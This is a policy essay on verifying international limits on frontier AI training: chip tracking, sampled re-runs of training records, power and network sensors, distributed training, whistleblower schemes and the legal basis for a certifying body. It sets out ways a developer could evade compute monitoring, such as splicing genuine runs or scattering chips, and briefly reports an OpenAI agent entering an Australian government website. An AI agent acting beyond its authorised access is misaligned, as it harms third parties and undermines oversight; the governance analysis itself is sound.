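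Inspectors could begin by counting the chips in declared data centres and installing cameras to confirm that none are removed. Scher and Thiergart say this could be done with existing technology if governments agreed to give inspectors access. Later, chips could help confirm their own location by replying to a signal from a trusted server, which would time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. This is precise enough to distinguish Singapore from Beijing, but not to identify the building a chip is in.

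The check depends on a secret key inside each chip. Scher and Thiergart think manufacturers would have to improve their security before anyone could rely on the check against a well-resourced state. Chips sold without the feature would need an additional device. If a chip stops replying, inspectors learn that something is wrong and who last had the chip, but they still have to find it.

Inspectors will have to find every chip sold before tracking starts, so delay makes their task much harder. Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the past 12 months account for about 60 per cent of all the computing power ever sold. If the total keeps growing at the same pace, it will rise from 20.2 million H100-equivalents in March 2026 to about 50 million by March 2027.

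### Producing only chips unsuited to training

Three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, go further in an October 2026 column for Mint that summarises a longer report they wrote with other researchers. They propose a "hardwired pause", in which factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models. Factories could still make chips that only run approved models, for example by building the weights of one model permanently into the circuits. Governments would then phase out the older chips. People could keep using AI, and researchers could still train models on a limited number of chips at internationally governed sites.

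Chips built for a single model already exist, but they lose their value when a better model appears. A pause would remove that drawback, but it would also give a privileged position to the companies whose models were built into the chips. The professors would limit this advantage through regulation. Enforcement would rely on ASML and the same few suppliers as chip tracking. Transporting one of ASML's most advanced lithography machines takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and the mirrors come only from the German firm Zeiss.

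The professors accept that it may be impossible to detect a small model trained on one computer. They argue that training a model significantly better than today's best would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and that a violator would have to convince the world throughout that the chips were doing something else. The argument is persuasive for the first year or two, but the professors also say the pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training methods improve.

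That is optimistic on current estimates of progress. Suppose the forbidden model needs 300,000 chips today. If the requirement fell threefold a year, it would take about 11,000 chips after three years, close to the size at which satellite images become unreliable, and about five chips after ten. If the requirement only halved each year, it would still fall to about 300 chips after ten years. These figures are a pessimistic case, because progress might slow considerably if nobody could train large models, and old chips would gradually fail. Even so, the plan cannot rely on large sites being easy to see for a decade.

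The pause would therefore depend on an early and thorough count of existing chips, as the professors acknowledge, and on owners giving them up within a few years. Giving them up would be expensive. Epoch AI estimates that servers and networks cost $26 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. At that rate, the 99 data centres it had mapped by late November 2026 contain about $400 billion worth.

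## Detecting forbidden work in declared data centres, scattered computers and secret research

An inspector who has located every data centre still does not know what the chips inside are doing. An operator can use the same chips to answer customers' questions one month and train a forbidden model the next. A search for large buildings would also miss training spread over many small sites and research into better methods, which may need no more chips than fit in a cupboard.

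### Checking a declared data centre without reading its secrets

Owners have good reason to keep inspectors away from their computers, because anyone who copied a frontier model's weights would have the whole product of its training. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit set out a way around this in 2023. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were processing, developers would keep records that explained each snapshot, and inspectors would track chip sales so that nobody could build up an unmonitored stock. Two reports from 2025, by Baker and colleagues and by Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, develop the idea. Combined, their proposals would work roughly like this:

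1. The owner records each large job, including the code, the training data and intermediate versions of the model. It gives inspectors only a "cryptographic commitment" to these files, a short string computed from them. Any change to a file would change the string, but nobody can work back from the string to the file.
2. The inspectors pick some stretches of the training at random. The owner sends the files for those stretches to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard together, where computers confirm that the files match the commitments.
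3. The neutral data centre re-runs each stretch. Starting from one intermediate version and using the declared data, it should arrive at approximately the next version.
4. The same computers test whether the model and its data obey the rules. Only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail", leaves the building.

Sampling reduces the computing that inspections need. Suppose a developer declares 1,000 stretches of training and has faked 100 of them. If inspectors re-run 22 at random, the chance that they hit at least one fake is 1 − 0.9^22, or about 90 per cent, and they use roughly 2 per cent of the original computing. But a developer could join the records of two genuine runs and present them as one. Only the join would be false, and 22 checks would find it about 2 per cent of the time. Baker and colleagues recommend running tests that need little computing on every stretch to catch this.

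Other tests make training records harder to fake. Inspectors can require the starting weights and the order of the training data to be verifiably random, and can check that the model best reproduces the data it was trained on most recently. Random ordering does not work when a model generates its own data during training, as in some later training of frontier models. Researchers have tried these tests in only a few experiments. Even an honestly reported run may not repeat exactly, because chips round numbers and the result depends on the order in which they add them. This problem looks manageable, since in some experiments the random differences were small compared with the signs of cheating.

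### Looking for work that nobody declared

Accurate records of the declared jobs do not rule out a secret one, so inspectors also have to confirm that the declared jobs account for everything the chips could have done. In a month, 10,000 H100s can do about 10^25 FLOP. If the owner declares jobs that add up to 8 × 10^24, the missing fifth could be idle time, inefficient code, or a secret training run twice the size that MIRI's treaty allows.

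Power sensors can help inspectors narrow down what work a data centre's chips have done. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to use them. Inspectors could assume that the owner runs its jobs efficiently and ask about any that took suspiciously long. They could estimate the number of operations from the power used. Or they could compare changes in power use with the pattern expected from the declared job. None of these methods is precise, because a chip's useful output can range from under 1 per cent to about 90 per cent of its theoretical maximum, depending on the job. When Meta trained Llama 3, its computing speed varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day. At a site with 100,000 H100s, 1 per cent of a month's work is 10^24 FLOP, so variation of that size could conceal a secret run large enough to break the strictest ban. Power accounting is much better suited to a limit of 10^26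 or 10^27 FLOP.

Inspectors could also attach devices to the network cables to sample the data passing between servers. Each device could fill a one-terabyte drive within ten seconds, so it would have to discard most of what it intercepted. Nobody has yet worked out how to prove from such samples which program the chips ran. The owner would also worry that the devices were spying. Baker and colleagues propose using the simplest possible design, having both sides examine it, and letting the owner take apart a random sample of the devices.

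The most precise evidence would come from the chips, which could sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a result. Nvidia and others already sell chips with a related feature, confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither reveals to the other. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot evaluation with Anthropic. Harack and colleagues think the feature could let verification start quickly. Baker and colleagues are more sceptical, and their argument is stronger when the suspect is a state, because the state controls the building and may also control the chip's designer. They report that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of this technology and related security features. Hardware flaws usually cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120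 billion.

### How long the equipment would take

States could start using whistleblower programmes, interviews and cameras at once, but equipment that checks computations still needs development. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They think devices outside the chips might take only several months to design, build and install. New security features inside chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's computing capacity.

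The estimate of several months is probably too optimistic for a complete system. Harack and colleagues say that the cost, difficulty and timing of their network-based scheme are uncertain, and the most accurate version of the sensors would require one for every chip, or millions in total. Progress also depends on funding, which has been small. Baker and colleagues counted $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading approach and expected another $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for a wider group of hardware projects. Together, these sums would buy at most about 450 H100s. A five-year timeline would end in 2030 only if governments had begun a serious effort in 2025.

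### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of the AI evaluator METR company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and some details of a model's design, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified (UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*). METR had less freedom to publish in June, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report (METR, 2026).

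UA.News reported that OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement and that both companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations.

Evaluators with METR's kind of access see more than most treaty inspectors would, because they can read internal documents and talk to staff as colleagues. But they have no legal right to be there, so the company can end the arrangement and a competitor can decline to invite them. They examine whether a company's models and practices are safe, whereas an inspector works for a public authority, applies an agreed rule and can report a refusal of access as a possible breach. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission is a closer model for an inspectorate, because it has stationed its own inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

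Another difference is that Anthropic is paying its first embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. They are right, because a firm that hopes to sell a developer other services has a reason to be lenient. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory, and points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*).

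If these evaluators work inside the companies for a year or two without leaking secrets, developers will find it harder to argue that inspection is impossible. Their record would be weaker evidence about foreign inspectors, because an American developer risks much less by admitting an American non-profit than by admitting a Chinese official.

### Training spread over many small sites

Developers normally train a large model in one place because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Newer methods let each site train its own copy for a while and then combine the results over an ordinary internet connection. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates the cost of training this way if no site had more computing power than 16 H100s, the most that MIRI's draft treaty lets anyone keep unregistered. The runs could last up to about two years.

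| Training compute (FLOP) | Sites | Cost of hardware | Compute for an equally good model at one site (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The last column shows how quickly scattered training becomes wasteful. Going from 625 sites to 4,706 costs almost nine times as much, but the compute needed to train an equally good model at a single site less than doubles. A developer could therefore break a low limit cheaply with scattered training, but one trying to match today's frontier this way would spend billions on a much weaker model.

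The estimates for large runs are also the least certain. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half of MIRI's limit. Rahman extrapolated the efficiency estimates from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model to as many as 250 times that number. He also assumed that the violator had enough good training data, which is doubtful at 10^26 FLOP. The estimate for 10^24 FLOP needs much less extrapolation.

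Satellites could not find any of these sites, but they would also miss a single site big enough for a 10^25 FLOP run, so scattering the chips mainly helps a violator avoid the registration requirement. The draft treaty prohibits small clusters from working together on a forbidden run, but an owner whose 16 chips were discovered could deny that they were part of anything larger.

A large network is harder to keep secret because it needs more staff, any of whom might report it. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each insider has a 1 per cent chance a year of doing so, and that one technician looks after five sites. A network of 625 sites would need 125 technicians, and the chance that at least one of them reported it within two years would be about 92 per cent. For two sites run by five people, the chance would be about 10 per cent.

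Rahman assesses six countermeasures and recommends four: a chip registry with location checks, whistleblower programmes, challenge inspections, and a limit on the memory as well as the computing power of unregistered clusters. He rates the registry and the whistleblower programmes as highly effective against companies and other non-state groups, but rates no measure as highly effective against a state. He rejects limits on internet speed because they would burden everyone, and monitoring of internet traffic because it would rarely work.

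The memory limit exists because some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, which lets a small site handle a larger model. Rahman estimates that the limit would force a violator to use about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality and raise the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run by roughly 50 per cent. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), an earlier summary of the same research, makes stronger claims, saying that the limit closes the loophole and nearly doubles the cost. It also assumes that a violator would need tens of thousands of sites. That may be true of the very largest runs, but the cheapest breach Rahman describes needs two sites, both already within the memory limit. Rahman works at MIRI, so the two publications are not independent.

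Challenge inspections would help once inspectors had a suspect, because records at one site could reveal other sites. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections a year of each other's nuclear forces. That number would be plenty for following up tips but far too few for searching at random.

### Research that needs few chips

Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given model, so a limit on compute becomes less effective over time unless governments also restrict research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check such a restriction. It cites a 2025 study by Barnett of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers developed about half of these innovations with less than 8 H100-equivalents, or around 10^21 FLOP in total. Eight H100s cost about $250,000, could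 do that much computation in four days, and would not have to be registered even under MIRI's treaty. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size.

The other half needed more, and an idea that works in a small experiment often fails in a large model. A secret team would therefore want to test its best ideas on bigger clusters, where inspectors might see them. It would also need people with rare skills. Scher estimates that the work of tens of thousands of people might need monitoring, although his range runs from thousands to tens of millions, depending on whether every software engineer counts.

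Automation weakens both of these limits. If AI systems do most of the research, a secret project needs fewer people who might talk, and a stolen or downloaded model could replace the missing experts. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem because chips are the only essential ingredient once AI systems are good enough at research.

His 28 measures fall into four groups:

- **Finding secret projects** (eight measures) relies mostly on whistleblowers, intelligence agencies, interviews, search warrants and sting operations.
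- **Monitoring declared organisations** (12) includes resident auditors, automated review of computer code, monitoring of employees' devices, and approval of research plans before work begins and of papers before publication.
- **Checking declared chips** (five) includes looking for new methods in training code and for forbidden research in the questions people put to AI models.
- **Keeping dangerous tools from spreading** (three) means preventing the development or theft of AI systems that can do research themselves, and protecting secret methods and data.

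Reviewing the training code on declared clusters is probably the most useful technical measure. If a team invented a method in secret and then used it to train a model on a large declared cluster, software could flag the unfamiliar method without showing the code to a human inspector. The review would not help if the team also had a large hidden cluster.

Scher also expects that criminalising the research would cut effort on it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, though he calls this speculative. Even 1 per cent could matter if it consisted of a few well-funded state projects.

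### The price in privacy and scientific freedom

Whistleblower rewards offer the best value. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Such programmes don't require monitoring researchers who obey the rules. They also suit large developers, where many people could report a violation. Google DeepMind, for example, listed 1,254 contributors to its first Gemini model. The body could reduce the risk of false accusations by paying only for reports it confirms.

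Rewards for informers work less well against a government, which may imprison them and will not pay a penalty that could fund the reward. Baker and colleagues suggest that relevant employees regularly visit a building the inspectors control, and that all visits last the same time, so that nobody can tell who reported something. A state running a secret project would not send the people who worked on it, although others might notice that they were missing. Scher adds that an offer of asylum should cover the informer's family.

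Interviews are more intrusive, but inspectors have used them elsewhere, and the Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to question staff at a facility. Scher suggests that the researcher's own government oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. An independent lawyer would be a better safeguard, because the government's presence could also frighten the researcher into silence.

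Lie detectors would make interviews worse. If 20 of 20,000 researchers were breaking the rules and a test were right 90 per cent of the time, it would catch 18 of them and wrongly accuse 1,998 others. Scher nonetheless lists research into better lie detection among his measures, since even a weak signal could prompt further investigation. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing the technology because governments could abuse it. They are right, especially as many of the governments that would join a global agreement already persecute dissidents.

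The burden of resident auditors would fall mostly on a few large companies, which are the most likely to do forbidden research and the best able to cope with the disruption. The auditors would see commercial secrets, but Anthropic has already accepted that risk with METR. The case for auditors is much weaker in universities, where research groups are numerous and small, and students come and go.

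Prior approval of research plans and papers would do the most harm to science. The United States treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, but few people outside weapons programmes need that information. AI methods are used in medicine, translation and most other sciences, and researchers usually publish them openly. Scher leaves open which research a treaty should ban, so nobody can yet say how much legitimate work reviewers would delay or suppress. He acknowledges that governments could use such powers for political repression. Even reviewing every AI paper would bring little benefit, because it would miss a disciplined team that had eight chips and never published.

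### Detection, deterrence and what is left

With the right equipment, inspectors could detect a large secret training run at a declared data centre if the limit was well above the measurement error. They would also have a good chance of finding a company's network of hundreds of small sites, because the company would have to make large payments and rely on many people to keep quiet.

Smaller breaches by companies are harder to detect but possible to deter. Inspectors might well miss a training run on two or 34 small sites, or a forbidden experiment inside a large laboratory. But a company has owners, lawyers and employees who can go to prison. If directors thought there was a 20 per cent chance that someone would report them, and that they would then lose their chips and customers, few would take the risk for a model they could not openly sell.

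Neither approach works well against a small team that a government protects. Its members have little to fear from the law, eight chips are practically impossible to find, and AI systems may soon do much of the work. Private individuals who modify a downloaded model at home are just as hard to find, though most of them can do less with the result. Governments that agree to limit training should therefore assume that methods will keep improving in secret, and lower the limit without waiting for proof.

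## Where the body's authority over states would come from

Most of the search methods above work only with somebody's permission. A chip register depends on a rule requiring owners to report, and interviews depend on governments letting their researchers talk. Authority is a recognised right to decide a matter or to demand access. It differs from influence, which METR has at Anthropic because the company values METR's opinion, and from force, which requires no recognition. Israel used force when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

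An AI body would need no special authority to publish an opinion that a country regulates AI badly, but it would need a legal right to enter that country's data centres. That right has to come from the country's consent or from the Security Council.

### The legal bases on offer

| Basis | Powers it can carry | How long a comparable body took |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Legal duties for states that ratify, including a duty to admit inspectors | Chemical Weapons Convention: over a decade of talks, then four years from signature to entry into force |
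| UN agency with its own treaty | Standards and audits, and inspections if the treaty provides for them | International Maritime Organization: ten years from the 1948 treaty to its entry into force |
| UN body created by the General Assembly | Studying, advising and convening | Scientific panel on AI: 11 months from the resolution to the first report |
| Summit declaration | Standards, reviews of willing countries and public lists | FATF: less than a year from the declaration to its first standards |
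| Private or mixed body | Access to companies by contract | World Anti-Doping Agency: nine months from the founding conference |

Only a treaty or a Security Council order can oblige a government to admit inspectors when it would prefer not to. Treaties take time, and in the United States 34 of the 100 senators can block one. A treaty that imposes few obligations can move faster. For example, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization within a year of China's proposal. Members can also leave a treaty, and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days' notice.

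A UN body could be set up by its own treaty, by the General Assembly or by the Security Council. ICAO and the IMO are UN agencies, but their powers come from their own treaties. The General Assembly can create a body by a vote, as it did with the scientific panel, but cannot give it power over states. The Security Council can bind every UN member. In September 2001, it ordered all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism 17 days after the attacks on the United States. France argued in September 2026 that AI falls within the Council's remit because it spreads dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The argument is sound, since the Council decides for itself what threatens peace. But any of the five permanent members, including the United States and China, can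 veto a resolution.

The FATF shows how a body created by a declaration can gain influence over states. At their Paris summit in July 1989, the G7 leaders asked for a task force to review cooperation against money laundering and report by the following April, but not to grade countries. It published its 40 Recommendations in 1990, its members then agreed to examine one another, and in 2000 it began naming countries that did not cooperate. Its mandate was temporary until 2019 and still states that it creates no legal rights or obligations. In 2005 the Security Council "strongly urged" all states to follow the FATF's standards, which gave this informal body some of the Council's authority.

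Given this precedent, Trager is probably right that governments could found a certifying body by declaration within months. The 2023 proposal by Trager and colleagues allowed slightly longer, giving governments six months after a summit to agree on the structure. However, the FATF didn't produce its first list until 11 years after it was founded.

A mixed public-private body could gain access to companies before a treaty was in place. The World Anti-Doping Agency is a private Swiss foundation that governments and the Olympic movement run together. Athletes accept its tests because they cannot compete otherwise. Governments could not formally bind themselves to a private foundation's code, so they added a UNESCO treaty, which took effect in 2007. The companies that signed the Paris Call could similarly give an AI body access by contract, but the body would have no right to a government's files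 and no authority over a developer that refused to sign.

### Inspection rights in nuclear and chemical treaties

The IAEA's inspection powers, the model for proposals for an "IAEA for AI", are weaker than they sound, and weakest over the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for AI. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA inspections of all their nuclear material. The five recognised nuclear powers, which include the United States and China, do not have to accept inspections, though they have volunteered some civilian sites.

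The standard agreement also lets the IAEA ask for a special inspection of places a state has not declared. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded one at two sites in North Korea. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA reported the country to the Security Council, which urged North Korea to cooperate but imposed no sanctions over its nuclear programme until 2006, after North Korea had tested a bomb.

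After the failure in Iraq, governments drew up the Additional Protocol of 1997, which requires states to declare more and lets inspectors visit more places and take environmental samples. Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site. Joining is voluntary, and about 140 states have brought a protocol into force. Iran applied it from 2003 to 2006 and from 2016 to 2021, and stopped both times when relations with other governments broke down.

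When the IAEA's board has referred states to the Security Council, the results have varied with the Council's politics. The Council imposed sanctions on Iran within a year of the board's 2006 referral, but did nothing about Syria, which the board referred in 2011 for secretly building a reactor. An AI agency that relied on the same procedure could never punish the United States or China, because either could veto the resolution.

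The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further on paper. Any member can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, and that state has no right to refuse. The convention's executive council can stop an abusive request, but only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. Inspectors must give at least 12 hours' notice before arriving in the country, and the state can then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site. The state may protect its secrets in the meantime by covering equipment, removing papers and logging off computers.

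No member has used this right in the nearly 30 years since the convention took effect, as Scher notes. The risks of making a request explain this better than successful deterrence does, because the US State Department has accused Russia, Syria, Iran and Myanmar of breaking the convention without requesting a challenge inspection of any of them. The accuser has to name a site, which may expose an informant. If inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the state has removed the evidence, the accuser looks foolish and the suspect looks innocent. The suspect can also respond with a request of its own. A 1998 US law further weakened the right by allowing the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

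Governments seem much more willing to accept inspections that don't imply an accusation. The United States and Russia carried out more than 300 under the New START treaty, which gave each side a yearly quota. An AI treaty should therefore let its inspectors make some visits by quota or at random. Scher suggests a different solution for suspected secret research, in which an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, would approve search warrants.

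The Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection timetable would also be too slow for AI. Twelve hours' notice plus 108 hours of waiting is five days, and 100,000 H100s can complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in three days. Letting the inspected state log off its computers would defeat the purpose of inspecting a data centre, because the computers are what inspectors need to examine.

### Whether certification needs any new authority

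Trager's design avoids most of these difficulties. On this view, the certifying body needs no authority over anyone, because it would only publish a verdict, which any person or organisation may do, and each member would then restrict trade under its own laws.

The body would not need a government's consent to issue a verdict or for a penalty to follow, but it would need consent to gather evidence, because its auditors would have to read the regulator's files and interview its staff. ICAO, for example, signs a memorandum with each state before auditing it. Governments usually agree because a refusal would look worse than a mediocre score, so the body could get access through its influence even without a legal right to it.

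Suppose the IAIO refused the United States a certificate because the country had no national regulator for frontier AI. The refusal would be lawful, and so would other members' trade restrictions if they respected trade law, but American law would not change. A US appeals court ruled in 2006 that later decisions by the members of the ozone treaty were not binding law in American courts, although the United States had ratified the treaty. A decision by a body founded by declaration would carry even less weight. Other members might also ignore the refusal. In March 2019 the EU's governments unanimously rejected the European Commission's money-laundering list after protests from Saudi Arabia and from the United States, four of whose territories were on it. The body would therefore have the right to fail a superpower, but the consequences would depend on whether its members were willing to act.

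Military projects are a harder case, because the 2023 proposal covers only civilian AI and each state would decide which of its projects were military. If a government took over a commercial data centre with 50,000 chips and declared it a defence site, the IAIO would immediately lose its remit there. Certification needs no new authority over military projects only because it does not cover them.

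Nuclear law has a partial remedy. A state without nuclear weapons may withdraw material from inspection to fuel submarine reactors, but it has to tell the IAEA how much, agree on how long the exemption will last and promise not to use the material in weapons. No state has yet used the clause, though Australia and Brazil have begun talks about arrangements for submarines. An AI standard could similarly require governments to report how many chips they had moved into military use. The reports would reveal something about their military capacity, but the certifier would at least know how many of a country's chips its certificate did not cover. Checking how those chips were used would require an arms control treaty.

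The third case is a state that never joined. A treaty cannot impose duties on outsiders without their consent, but naming them on a list imposes none. The FATF's first list, in June 2000, named 15 non-member countries and territories, including Russia, Israel and the Philippines. They protested, but most changed their laws, and the list was empty by late 2006. Russia joined in 2003 and Israel in 2018. Trager's body could also list non-members without any new legal power. The danger is that auditors could misjudge a country that has not agreed to an audit, because they would have to assess its enforcement from public documents. The body should keep "not assessed" separate from "failed", and members should not restrict trade with a country for being "not assessed" unless it had refused a reasonable request for an audit.

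### Where governments stand in December 2026

The United States opposes any international body with power over AI. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected all attempts to "assert centralized control and global governance of AI" at the Security Council in September 2025 (Briefly's *U.S. breaks with UN on global AI oversight*). He said much the same in India in February 2026. The break-in at Hugging Face did not change the policy. President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology, and Kratsios told the Security Council the next day that a "global regulator" would not secure a prosperous future (MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*).

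Kratsios also said that Americans' representatives would regulate for Americans and that other governments should do the same for their own people. Taken literally, this permits other countries to write strict AI laws and refuse imports that do not meet them, which is how Trager's scheme would work. Washington would probably still object once American companies lost sales. Washington does accept some cooperation. Kratsios wants UN bodies to share best practices, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. The summit between Trump and Xi Jinping that week produced an "incident line" for AI emergencies, according to The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*.

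China does not oppose international oversight within the UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called at the Security Council for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders. He also attacked countries for forming an "us-versus-them clique" in technology, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. China would therefore probably resist a certification club that Western governments founded without it. It also risks little by supporting UN oversight while the United States blocks it, and it has not agreed in any of these statements to accept foreign inspectors in its data centres.

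The EU is more favourable, though not united. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen signed the September appeal, but France, Italy and Poland did not sign at the launch, DCNews reported. France's absence evidently did not mean it opposed international rules, since two days later its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged states to write common rules within the UN and set up a global governance mechanism (Xinhua).

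Britain wants an AI agreement through the G20. Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the UN Security Council that Britain was working towards "a single set of global principles and standards" (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the 2027 G20 summit. The compact would keep humans in control of AI, require developers to report risks and incidents, let independent experts assess them, and ensure that the public benefits (IBTimes UK, *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*).

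The compact would be a summit declaration, like the one that founded the FATF, but nothing Burnham has listed is an organisation that certifies or inspects. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain also intends to seek this agreement before passing its own AI law. Britain would therefore be asking others to accept a standard it had not yet put into law. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs both the United States and China. That is true of a G20 agreement, since the group works by consensus, but a smaller group could issue its own declaration without them.

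The Finnish and Norwegian sponsors of the September appeal have left open whether the institution should be part of the UN. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has endorsed exploring such an institution (WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026)). Russia, which also has a veto, told the Security Council that each state should decide on its own controls and that any talks should be between governments and proceed by consensus, Xinhua reported. Russia's position would rule out a mixed body with companies as members.

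The General Assembly will hold an informal meeting on responsible AI on 15 December, according to Biometric Update, but an informal meeting cannot create an institution. Several legal bases would not need American agreement. Willing countries could sign a treaty or issue a declaration, the General Assembly could vote to set up an advisory body, and companies could grant access by contract. A declaration is probably the quickest way to start certifying regulators. But none of these would give inspectors a right to enter American data centres unless the US government or the companies consented.

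### The sovereignty objection

People who live under a rule should be able to remove whoever made it. American voters can replace a Congress that regulates AI badly, but they could not vote out an international committee. The problem gets worse after a country joins, because the committee could then bind people to new standards that their representatives never approved. An open society would also comply more faithfully than a closed one, since its courts, journalists and opposition parties would expose cheating. A democracy could therefore give up control over a technology central to its defence while a closed state only promised to do the same.

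The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* makes a cruder version of this case. It responds to more than 1,200 employees of AI companies who asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. It argues that nobody could verify China's compliance, so an agreement would slow only the United States. It compares the plan with the Paris climate agreement, under which it says America committed to sharp emissions cuts while China's kept rising.

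The Paris agreement is a poor example of lost sovereignty, because each country chose its own target and faces no penalty for missing it, and the United States has left twice. The claim that no one could check China is also too broad. Large data centres give off a great deal of heat, although the article says that AI gives off nothing a satellite could observe. The objection is much stronger against limits that depend on finding small or military sites, where inspectors would struggle.

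Supporters of an agreement between the U.S. and China do not assume that the two countries trust each other. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports the view of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that any deal with authoritarian governments needs either strong verification or terms so limited that cheating would bring no decisive military advantage. Certification of regulators probably meets the second condition, because a country that cheated on its audit would gain little militarily. A ban on large training runs does not meet it, so it would have to rely on verification.

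The usual reply to the objection about voters is that joining an organisation is itself an exercise of sovereignty, and that a country can leave. This is convincing for a body that audits national regulators, because each parliament still writes its own law and can reject a new standard if it accepts losing certification. It is less convincing if leaving means losing access to advanced chips, since consent under that pressure is not entirely free. The reply is weakest for a body that could forbid a training run. MIRI's draft treaty lets one official lower the compute limit for 30 days without governments' prior agreement, and a democracy would have good reason to insist on a narrower emergency power.

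Other countries have sovereignty too. An OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website in June 2026, and Australians cannot vote out the American officials who decide how OpenAI tests its models. International law already recognises this kind of complaint. In 1941 a tribunal ruled in favour of the United States, holding Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter that had damaged farms in Washington state. It ruled that no country may let its territory be used to cause serious harm of this kind in another. But the tribunal could decide the case only because Canada had agreed to arbitration, and Australia has no comparable agreement with the United States about AI.

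## What would make certification legitimate

A certifying body could act lawfully and still have no good claim to support. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has that right. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) count an institution as ruling if it issues rules and rewards compliance or penalises non-compliance. On that definition, the body Trager proposes would rule even without legal power over states, because its verdicts would affect their trade.

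To be legitimate, a certifier needs both a right to rule and public belief in that right. Without the right, it cannot justify the harm it does by refusing certification. Its members will also soon stop enforcing its decisions if the public doesn't believe in that right, because they would be giving up trade for a body their voters distrust.

Buchanan and Keohane argue that an institution can be legitimate without being fully just, because people disagree about what global justice requires and waiting for perfectly just institutions would mean going without useful ones. If a certifier is legitimate, a government that thinks it was wrongly refused certification still has a reason to appeal and reapply instead of ignoring the decision.

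### Participation, procedure and results

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf traced legitimacy to participation and results, and Vivien Schmidt later added the quality of the procedures that link them. For a certifier, participation is mainly about who votes on the standard, procedure is about whether auditors treat similar countries alike and explain their decisions, and results are about whether certified countries control dangerous AI any better. Lisa Dellmuth and colleagues ran a survey experiment in four countries, published in 2019, and found that both the procedures and the performance of international organisations affected how legitimate people thought they were.

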